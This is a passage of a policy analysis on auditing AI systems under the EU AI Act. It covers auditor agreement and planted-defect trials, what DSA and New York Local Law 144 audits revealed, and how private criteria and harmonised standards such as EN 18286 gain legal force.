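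AESIA says the sandbox tested the checklists "successfully", but the manual contains no figures. It calls the sandbox a "theoretical testing environment" that includes a simulated conformity assessment. The closing announcement does not report whether any system failed the verification or how often the authorities disagreed with a company's ratings. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act (2025)* mentions a plan to use the first participants' results in a report on best practice, which would be a good place to publish these figures.

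A smaller German pilot, described in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), ran for about five months with two companies that were developing medical devices. Both products were at an early stage and had no legally compliant test data, so no technical testing took place. The companies received guidance on how the AI Act, medical device law and the GDPR overlap. The final report recommends checking that suitable test data exist before admitting a project. Such a check might have made this pilot more useful as a test of criteria.

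There appears to be no public record of a certificate issued under ForHumanity's AI Act schemes. Companies can keep certificates private, so some may exist, but outsiders have no completed case to examine. By contrast, Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD issued its first certificate under IEEE CertifAIEd, a private AI ethics scheme, to an Austrian logistics start-up. One successful application doesn't show whether the scheme would have rejected a weaker applicant.

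### Agreement between independent auditors

If a certificate depends on which auditor a provider happens to hire, buyers cannot rely on it. The obvious check is to have two auditors judge the same system without talking to each other. In this invented example, they apply 100 criteria:

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First auditor passes** | 80 | 7 |
| **First auditor fails** | 7 | 6 |

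They agree on 86 per cent of the criteria, which sounds good. But each auditor passes 87 criteria, and two people who handed out that many passes at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck. The formula, which *CUAAudit (2026)* uses to compare AI models that judge the work of other AI systems, is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.86, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both auditors would pass a criterion by chance with probability 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.757 and fail it with probability 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.017, so pₑ is 0.774. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

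The two auditors each fail 13 criteria, but only six of these are the same. Under ForHumanity's rule against partial certification, both would refuse the certificate, so their final decisions match. But a provider that fixed every problem on the first auditor's list would still have seven to fix for the second.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how many criteria the system meets. If the auditors had both passed 43 criteria, both failed 43 and disagreed on the other 14, with each passing seven of those, they would still agree on 86 per cent, but kappa would be 0.72. A scheme owner should therefore publish all four numbers in the table and test the criteria on some systems with many faults. One trial is also not enough, because even with 100 criteria, the 95 per cent interval around a kappa of 0.38 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

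The TERE4AI study found high agreement between experts but a low coefficient. Five experts in AI ethics rated 37 requirements that the tool had written for two open-source systems, one of which ranks résumés. On each of four questions, such as whether a requirement was correct, pairs of experts gave the same verdict, favourable or unfavourable, 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people, was between −0.13 and 0.16. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, so there was little variation for the experts to agree on.

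The experts rated the wording of requirements, not whether a system met them, so the study does not measure how well auditors agree. The experts did disagree about the legal classification of the other system, which analyses medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell. Auditors who disagree about the classification are unlikely to reach the same verdict on a system, so a scheme owner should test agreement on classification first.

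Two other studies come closer to audit work. In *AIReg-Bench (2025)*, six people with legal training judged whether excerpts from technical documentation complied with the Act. Three of them judged each excerpt. Even after a training session, their agreement was only moderate, and the researchers considered it too low to support strong conclusions.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework (2026)* reports on two assessors who scored security measures from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by one level in another 11. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can count such near misses as partial agreement, but its value depends on how heavily it penalizes larger differences. It was 0.58 with one common weighting and 0.73 with another, so the people running an audit scheme should choose the weighting before they see the results.

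The assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a measure without evidence that it was in force. For instance, a company might write that it scans its software for vulnerabilities but not show that a failed scan would stop a release. In the study, doubtful cases received the lower score. It would be better for the criterion to name the required evidence, such as the log of a release blocked by a scan.

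An agreement test should also let the auditors collect their own evidence. If both receive the same file, the test measures only whether they interpret it alike. Two auditors of the ranking tool who understood the criterion in the same way would still have reached opposite verdicts if one had stopped at the traces and the other had asked for the live logs.

There appears to be no published trial in which several auditors separately audited the same AI system against criteria for the AI Act. Cost is one likely reason, since a provider would have to open its records several times for a single certificate. A scheme owner could limit the expense by having a second auditor recheck perhaps 20 criteria in every tenth audit.

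### Planted defects

Auditors can all agree and still be wrong, especially if they took the same course. A trial with known faults can reveal such shared errors. TERE4AI's developers also had an AI model rate the 37 requirements, and its correctness ratings matched the experts' majority every time. That majority had found none of the requirements incorrect, so a program that approved everything would have matched it too.

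To create a better trial, the scheme owner takes a system that seems to meet the criteria, copies it into a test environment and introduces faults. For the ranking tool, these might include:

- an export that loses recruiters' decisions after the nightly recalculation;
- a test report for version 4.1 in the file for version 4.2;
- wrong labels in 3 per cent of the training records, where the file claims 1 per cent;
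- automatic deletion of logs after five months, although Article 19 requires at least six;
- an accuracy figure that comes from the training data.

Someone other than the drafter should choose the faults, preferably from real complaints and incidents, because a drafter will tend to think of faults that the criteria already catch. The auditor should know that the system may contain faults, but not how many. The scheme owner must also count false alarms, since an auditor who marked every criterion as failed would catch every fault.

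Suppose, in another invented example, that an auditor finds 12 of 15 planted defects, or 80 per cent. The simple formula for the margin of error gives a range of 60 to just over 100 per cent, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If an auditor finds 12 of 15 faults, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 55 to 93 per cent. The auditor may be missing nearly half of such faults or hardly any. If another auditor found nine of the 15 using a different draft of the criteria, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the scheme owner should not choose a draft on that basis alone.

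Finding 48 of 60 defects would narrow the interval to between 68 and 88 per cent. Giving the same 15 defects to four auditors would be less informative than using 60 different defects, because all four may miss the same well-hidden defect.

Putting all the defects into one system is an efficient way to measure how many an auditor finds, but it makes the certification decision too easy. An auditor with an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each defect would almost certainly find at least one of 15 and refuse the certificate. If the system had only one defect, the same auditor would wrongly certify it one time in five. The scheme owner should therefore also prepare several copies with a single serious defect each, and some with none.

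The missed defects show what needs repair. If no criterion covers the defect, the scheme has a gap. If a criterion covers it but names evidence that could not reveal it, as with the trace of ten applicants, the drafter should change the evidence. If the auditor overlooked evidence in the file, the auditor needs better training or more time.

No published trial of AI Act criteria appears to have used planted defects. The emotion recognition software would be a convenient first test, because Autischer and colleagues have put both the weak rebuilt model and the improved one online. A scheme owner could remove the published results, give each model to different auditors without telling them which one they had, and see whether the verdicts differed.

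## What compulsory private audits have shown

Two other laws already require private audits, and experience with them can partly make up for the missing trials of AI Act criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an auditor every year. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit of their automated hiring tools. Only some of the lessons apply to the AI Act because, unlike these two laws, it is a product-safety law.

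Many of the audits under both laws have been weak. This may be because the criteria were too vague or too narrow, the auditors lacked data, or the authorities failed to act. Better criteria can fix the first problem, but they help only a little when auditors lack data and do almost nothing when authorities fail to act.

### How the platform audits work

Article 37 of the DSA requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check whether these companies meet their duties on content moderation, advertising, the protection of minors and recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. They also check how the companies deal with "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so these audits should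 soon cover an AI chatbot too.

The first 19 services published their audit reports in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert (2025) in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia. The audited company pays the auditor, as is usual for audits. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) doubts that accounting firms know enough about content moderation and notes that many of them already did business with the platforms.

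The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules on method. Auditors need "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that they have missed no errors or omissions. For each duty, they conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

Under the regulation's preamble, auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. A platform could therefore pass by setting itself a generous deadline and meeting it.

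### What the auditors found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers the second round of audits, gives the fullest count. KPMG itself audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
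| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and only Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on individual duties, presumably because one or two failures are usually enough for a negative opinion. Readers learn very little from the overall opinions because almost every service fails. ForHumanity's refusal to certify partial compliance could have the same effect if it had as many criteria and its clients were as large.

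The improvement between the rounds is less certain than it appears in the table. Four of the 23 services were new to the audits. The percentages for single duties also exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, which made up 20 per cent for one service. Some results got worse. Negative conclusions on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content, rose from 15 to 43 per cent.

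Wikipedia had the same auditor in both rounds. It received no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in the second. Part of this increase may come from how KPMG counted the conclusions. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article.

Some third-round reports were still missing on 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) published *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, which gives no overall count of findings.

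### Criteria that the audited company defines

KPMG's figures for the duties on systemic risk show how much the wording of a duty matters.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment (Article 34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess the risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

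Keeping documents is easier than reducing risks, which explains some of the difference. But auditors rarely failed a platform on the two open-ended duties either. They usually passed it with comments. Albert, who read all 19 first-round reports, found that these comments were generally vague requests for clearer policies or better records.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined EY's audit of Facebook. Under "audit criteria", EY copied the text of the law and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. EY's contract specified that the firm would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined "timely" handling of users' complaints as within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which it would block the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in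 which EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

This approach can miss a fault that any user could find. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but did not save users' choice of it. EY did not mention the problem, probably because it had never worked out whether an option that keeps resetting satisfies the law.

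Solarova and Pecher (2026) found the same weakness in four first-round reports. They concluded that undefined terms had left platforms and auditors to set their own benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a duty to let users label paid content. All eight passed, but their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different rigour, so the passes do not all mean the same thing.

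Auditors say in their defence that the law gave them no benchmarks. Zornetta largely accepts this, and argues that without shared benchmarks it is practically impossible to determine reasonable assurance. KPMG found that subjective interpretation still limited the second-round audits of systemic risk, although the audit firm Forvis Mazars had told the Commission that platforms and auditors would have a common understanding of the criteria by then.

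Holznagel replies that an auditor who avoids interpreting the law ends up relying on the platform's interpretation. He also shows that auditors could have done better without waiting for the Commission. For example, when FTI had to decide whether X's terms of service were in "clear, plain" language, it ran readability tests and stated its benchmark.

Better criteria would help. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which a user's own statement of age is not sufficient proof. According to Scott and Jahangir, most companies now compare their child protection measures with these guidelines, which they had not done the year before. A private scheme could similarly define the AI Act's open terms, as long as the scheme owner, not the audited provider, writes the definitions.

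### Plenty of access, little testing

Poor access to data is a weaker explanation for the platform audits. The delegated regulation entitles auditors to documents, algorithms, test environments and interviews with staff, and to relevant data held by contractors. EY wrote that Facebook had "cooperated fully". One exception was X, which told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data but failed to produce the assessment.

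The auditors made little use of these rights. Holznagel found that EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give an opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. EY's reason was that algorithms may not work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases, but these risks seem more like reasons to examine the algorithms. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check whether Facebook confirms reports of illegal content. It did not report sending hundreds of test reports through different screens and in different languages.

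The delegated regulation is partly responsible, because it requires tests only where the auditor still has reasonable doubts after other checks. A good criterion can address this by specifying the test. For Article 38, the auditor could choose the feed without profiling, close the app, reopen it the next day and check which feed appears.

FTI made a similar mistake despite its stricter approach. It reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X gave outside researchers proper access to public data, which contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings. Asking a few researchers to request the data would have been a better check.

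Auditors found faults where they could compare a published number with a record. Zornetta reports that they identified material inaccuracies in the transparency reports of nearly all the first 19 services. However, few auditors systematically compared those reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions, although this would have shown whether a platform had reported the same decisions consistently in both.

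### Findings that nobody has to act on

The most serious gaps in the audits appeared where the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties in the first round, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The auditors' industry group, the European Contact Group, recommends withholding a conclusion in many such cases because the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding these conclusions, and his argument is convincing because an auditor can always state what evidence an opinion is based on.

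X's audits show how a company can take advantage of auditors withholding conclusions on duties under investigation. FTI gave conclusions despite the Commission's investigation and found that X had failed to assess and reduce systemic risks properly. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation, and KPMG counted no negative conclusions for X on any single duty in that second round. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, while EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason.

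A negative finding may also leave a company's practices unchanged. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

More precise criteria would not have stopped X from changing auditors or made Pornhub comply. Those problems are mostly up to the Commission to address, though a scheme's audit rules could help a little. They could forbid auditors to withhold a conclusion just because an authority is investigating, and require a new auditor to respond to each of the previous auditor's open findings.

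The Commission's defence, set out in the preamble to its regulation, is that audits are one of several sources of information for regulators. The Commission also enforces the DSA by other means. By January 2026, it had opened 15 investigations following requests for information, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. It has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. It appears not to have formally commented on the quality of the audits, but it is now collecting evidence for an evaluation of the whole law, as it announced in *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

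### Where the comparison with the AI Act fails

DSA auditors judge how a very large company runs a service that already has millions of users, while an auditor under the AI Act judges one system with a stated purpose, usually before sale. "Appropriate accuracy" is a vague requirement for a tool that ranks job applicants, but an auditor can at least collect applications and count the tool's mistakes. DSA auditors cannot take a similar sample of "effects on civic debate". Auditors would therefore probably cope better with the AI Act's language than the DSA results suggest, and harmonised standards should eventually make that language more precise.

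In other respects, the DSA record is too favourable a guide to audits under the AI Act. The DSA requires a platform to undergo an audit, grant access and publish the report, whereas a provider of hiring software can refuse all three because its audit is voluntary. If accounting firms with legal rights of access seldom tested algorithms, a private auditor who depends on a contract for access may well test even less.

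The problem of self-set benchmarks carries over almost unchanged, because the AI Act also lets providers choose their own metrics and thresholds.

### New York's single number

Local Law 144 has the opposite problem. Its criterion is precise but too narrow.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. These requirements have applied since 5 July 2023. The auditor need only compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, so the audit can miss discrimination by age or disability.

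For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest group's share. Two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. But *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the impact ratio, argues that the metric cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Its analysis of real recruitment data found the same weakness.

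Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications, and 18 of those are from men, then men are nine times as likely as women to be considered.

The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Some auditors have tried to do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out private criteria for the law that add governance and risk assessment, which it treats as prerequisites for a rigorous bias calculation. Employers can presumably still choose an auditor who only calculates the ratio.

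Better criteria could fix most of this by measuring selection at the point where recruiters stop reading, covering more groups and setting a pass mark.

### Data that employers and vendors control

Access to data is a bigger obstacle in New York than under the DSA. Auditors are supposed to use historical data from the employer's own use of the tool or, in some circumstances, from other employers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors and other practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors.

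Even when auditors receive data, the data can be poor. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analysed audits conducted under the law and found problems with data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Audit criteria can require a minimum number of applicants per group and a count of those whose sex or race is unknown, but they cannot force a vendor to hand over the records.

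### Employers who publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The employers without reports did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions and lets each employer judge whether its tool does so. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

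The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to catch such cases. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one. One company may account for several of the 17 instances.

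Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the review also criticised the department for handling complaints inconsistently and doing little to look for violations itself. Relying on complaints works poorly for this law because applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know exists. No audit criterion could have solved this problem, since an auditor can apply criteria only after somebody has ordered an audit. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

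The comparison with the AI Act is also limited here. New York puts the duty on the employer, whereas the AI Act puts most duties on the provider, whose single assessment can cover a tool that 40 employers use. Audits under Local Law 144 also measure only one kind of harm, and the law requires only that the results be published. Under the AI Act, the system must meet a range of requirements before it is sold.

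The risk that companies will exempt themselves also exists under the AI Act, because providers make the initial judgement under Article 6(3) on their own. But they must register the exemptions they claim, which at least gives authorities a list to check, whereas New York's law requires no record from an employer that decides its tool falls outside the law.

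## What would make private criteria legally sufficient

An audit under Local Law 144 has legal weight because New York City requires it, even if it measures little. By contrast, the provider of the ranking tool could meet every criterion in ForHumanity's catalogue and would still have to show a market surveillance authority, article by article, that the tool complies with the AI Act.

### Why private criteria carry no presumption

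A tool that meets a cited harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the tool has to explain what is wrong with it. Private criteria don't give rise to that presumption, so a provider that relies only on them has to explain why they were adequate.

Private organisations write the harmonised standards too. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standardisation organisations responsible for AI, are private-law bodies, and their joint committee, JTC 21, has worked on AI since June 2021. Their standards differ from ForHumanity's criteria in the role that public authorities play. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission says that it requests the standard, monitors the drafting, assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes the reference in the Official Journal. The EU's Court of Justice relied on this supervision in *James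 Elliott Construction* (2016) when it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

A standard gains legal effect when it is cited, and can lose it if a member state or the European Parliament objects and the Commission restricts or withdraws the reference. ForHumanity's criteria have gone through none of these steps. ForHumanity chose the subject and decides when the text is final, and no authority can require it to change the wording.

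Private criteria could gain weight in four ways, which differ greatly in what they leave for the provider to prove.

| Route | Source of its weight | What the provider must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption into a harmonised standard (Article 40) | Citation by the Commission | That it meets the standard, and every requirement the standard does not cover |
| Common specification (Article 41) | An implementing act of the Commission | The same |
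| Use by a notified body | The notified body's own decision | Whatever the notified body still doubts |
| Accredited certification | An accreditation body's confirmation that the certifier is competent | Conformity with the whole Act |

### Adoption into a standard or a common specification

A scheme owner that wants its criteria in a harmonised standard has to propose them to JTC 21, usually through a national standards body, and persuade the other experts. The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft, and the Commission checks the final text.

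Many private criteria would have difficulty meeting the Commission's checklist. It calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, which is hard to reconcile with a fairness threshold picked by each company's ethics committee. Drafters should also avoid interpreting the law, but the criterion on planted errors explicitly interprets the words "remain aware". Tests must be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. ForHumanity's demand for an ethics committee would fail that last point. The rule cannot apply strictly to quality management, since Article 17 concerns the provider's organisation, but it would apply to criteria for accuracy or human oversight. The criterion that a recruiter's decision must replace the ranking in every later step would fit the rule much better, because it concerns what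 the tool does.

Adoption also takes some control away from the scheme owner. CEN-CENELEC takes over the exploitation rights in what experts contribute, and its national members sell the resulting standard. Contributors may keep using their own text only if this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. ForHumanity charges licence fees for its criteria, so it could face a dispute over whether its catalogue competes with the standard.

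ForHumanity appears to take part in JTC 21 as a liaison organisation, a status that lets outside bodies send experts and comment on drafts. It has no vote, because only the national standards bodies vote. The Commission named 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as examples of civil society groups active in the committee. Taking part does not mean that the committee has examined ForHumanity's AI Act catalogue, and neither JTC 21 nor the Commission appears to have endorsed it. For a buyer, "involved in writing the EU standards" is information only about the organisation's expertise.

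Common specifications under Article 41 would in principle be quicker, and the Commission is free to borrow good private criteria when it writes them. A provider that does not follow a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. But in its February 2026 reply, the Commission wrote that it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Following guidance creates no presumption of conformity, though an authority would find it awkward to penalise a provider for doing so. A scheme owner could therefore gain some persuasive weight with little effort by aligning its criteria with any guidance the Commission issues.

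### Notified bodies and accreditation

A notified body can use private criteria as an aid, but it must judge a biometric system against the Act itself. Private certifiers can have a more formal role under Article 33, which lets a notified body subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees and the subcontractor meets the requirements for notified bodies. A certifier with a good face recognition laboratory could run the tests this way, though the notified body would remain fully responsible for the result. Subcontracting would not help with hiring software, which no notified body assesses under Annex VII.

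An accreditation body accredits the certifier, and evaluates the certification scheme only to decide whether certifiers can apply it consistently. ISO/IEC 17067, the international guide to product certification schemes, describes what a scheme should contain. Under the simplest type of scheme, the certifier tests a sample of the product once, while under more demanding types it keeps checking the product, the production process or the management system after issuing the certificate. A provider that releases a new version every month needs one of these more demanding types, because a one-off test would cover only the version tested.

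European accreditation bodies evaluate schemes under a common procedure, EA-1/22. The scheme owner applies to one national body, which examines the scheme and consults its counterparts, so the owner does not have to start again in every country. No ForHumanity scheme for the AI Act appears to have completed this evaluation. Passing it would make a scheme easier to market, since certifiers in several countries could then seek accreditation for it. It would not show that the criteria interpret Article 14 or 15 correctly, because accreditors have no authority to settle what the Act means.

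Scheme owners will soon have a more specific guide, ISO/IEC 42107, on developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. It was still a committee draft in February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 17067, it covers how to build a scheme and would not give the scheme legal force.

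### How EN 18286 became the first standard

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first standard to complete the main route. In 2023, the Commission requested standards by 30 April 2025. JTC 21 missed that date and a later one in August 2025.

In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They also allowed drafts to skip the final formal vote if the vote at the end of the public enquiry was positive.

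EN 18286 could not take that shortcut. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft failed both voting requirements because too few national members voted for it and those that did represented too little of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments on a draft of about 55 pages. The project editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the experts set aside five days in London in early March for the remaining objections.

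The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and this time the national members approved the text. CEN-CENELEC published it in July. The earlier failed vote caused surprisingly little delay, and the standard still came out before its late 2026 target. Most of the objections may have concerned details that were easy to fix, and the pressure to deliver something may also have made a few members more willing to approve the text. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the committee keeps its working documents confidential.

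### When the Commission cited it, and for which articles

Sources differ on the legal status of EN 18286. In July, BSI described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity", but the Commission had not yet cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) more cautiously expected the citation "later in 2026". The iTeh catalogue lists the standard as neither published nor harmonised, but its entry seems out of date, since the last event it records is the June vote.

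EN 18286 has been a cited harmonised standard since mid-October 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the citing act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard took effect. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, which is compatible with the earlier date if the announcement came a few days after publication.

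A harmonised standard's Annex ZA matches its clauses to the legal requirements and so shows how far the presumption of conformity extends. For EN 18286, the relevant article is Article 17, on quality management, as Adam Leon Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* when the draft was out for comment. CEN-CENELEC also describes the standard as addressing risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but it only requires a provider to have procedures for these subjects. Complying with it does not establish that the ranking tool's data are representative or that recruiters can override the tool, so it gives no presumption for Articles 9 to 15.

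Even the presumption for Article 17 is open to challenge. Article 40(1) provides a presumption of conformity with "the requirements set out in Section 2" (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. A recital in the European Commission's request for standards similarly ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, although the request also asked for a standard on quality management. On a strict reading, a lawyer could argue that citing EN 18286 creates no presumption. An authority would probably not make that argument against a provider that had followed a standard the Commission requested, checked and cited for this purpose, but a careful provider should still keep evidence that it meets each of Article 17's thirteen elements.

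The presumption, whatever its exact strength, comes from meeting the standard, not from holding a certificate. A certificate to EN 18286 from a private certifier is only evidence that the provider meets the standard, and an authority can check for itself whether that is true. This suggests that the simplest way for ForHumanity or any other scheme owner to gain legal weight is to replace its own criteria on quality management with the clauses of EN 18286, cite them by number, and list anything extra separately. An auditor's finding would then at least concern a text recognised in law.

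### The standards still missing

For the properties of the system itself, no cited standard exists yet.

| Standard | Subject | Articles | Latest documented stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In enquiry since May 2026; German comments closed on 11 November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | In enquiry; German comments closed on 7 October 2026 |
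| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Ready to go to the Commission before enquiry, February 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | 10 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | System logging | 12 (in part) | Enquiry closed on 10 February 2026 |

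The dates for risk management come from iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and most of the other dates come from ETUC's February newsletter.

The catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date for the risk management standard. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after publication. At the same pace, it would cite the risk management standard around the end of June, five months before the requirements apply to the ranking tool. A failed enquiry vote like the one on EN 18286 could use up most of those five months. The standards on data and bias were further behind and will probably arrive later.

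ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission had proposed linking the dates for high-risk systems to the availability of standards. The final amendment set fixed dates instead, so such delays will no longer postpone the obligations. A provider may therefore have to complete its first conformity assessment with a standard for its quality management system but none for its data. It will then need another documented method for Article 10, and private criteria are an obvious candidate.

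Scheme owners will probably have to rewrite their criteria as each standard appears. If the final text on human oversight treats awareness and testing differently from the planted-error criterion, a provider that still uses that criterion will have to explain the difference.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies hold or are considering an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for their AI management system. The Commission examined whether the standard could cover Article 17 and decided that it could not. It found that the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the aims of their management systems.

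The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Suppose the ranking tool overlooks good applicants over 60 and no employer has complained. A provider whose main objectives are growth and customer satisfaction could rate this as a small risk. Under the Act the risk is serious, because applicants lose the chance of a job even if the provider's business is unaffected.

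The aims differ in a similar way. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI according to its own policy, and lets it omit controls if it gives reasons. The draft of EN 18286 says that quality can be understood as "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the Act imposes on providers. For example, a company cannot omit serious-incident reporting just because it thinks incidents are unlikely.

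CEN and CENELEC added to the confusion in early 2026 by holding an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, which would put "EN" in front of its number. According to ETUC's February newsletter, they do not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act. An "EN" on a certificate shows that European bodies adopted the standard, but the standard supports the law only if it is also referenced in the Official Journal.

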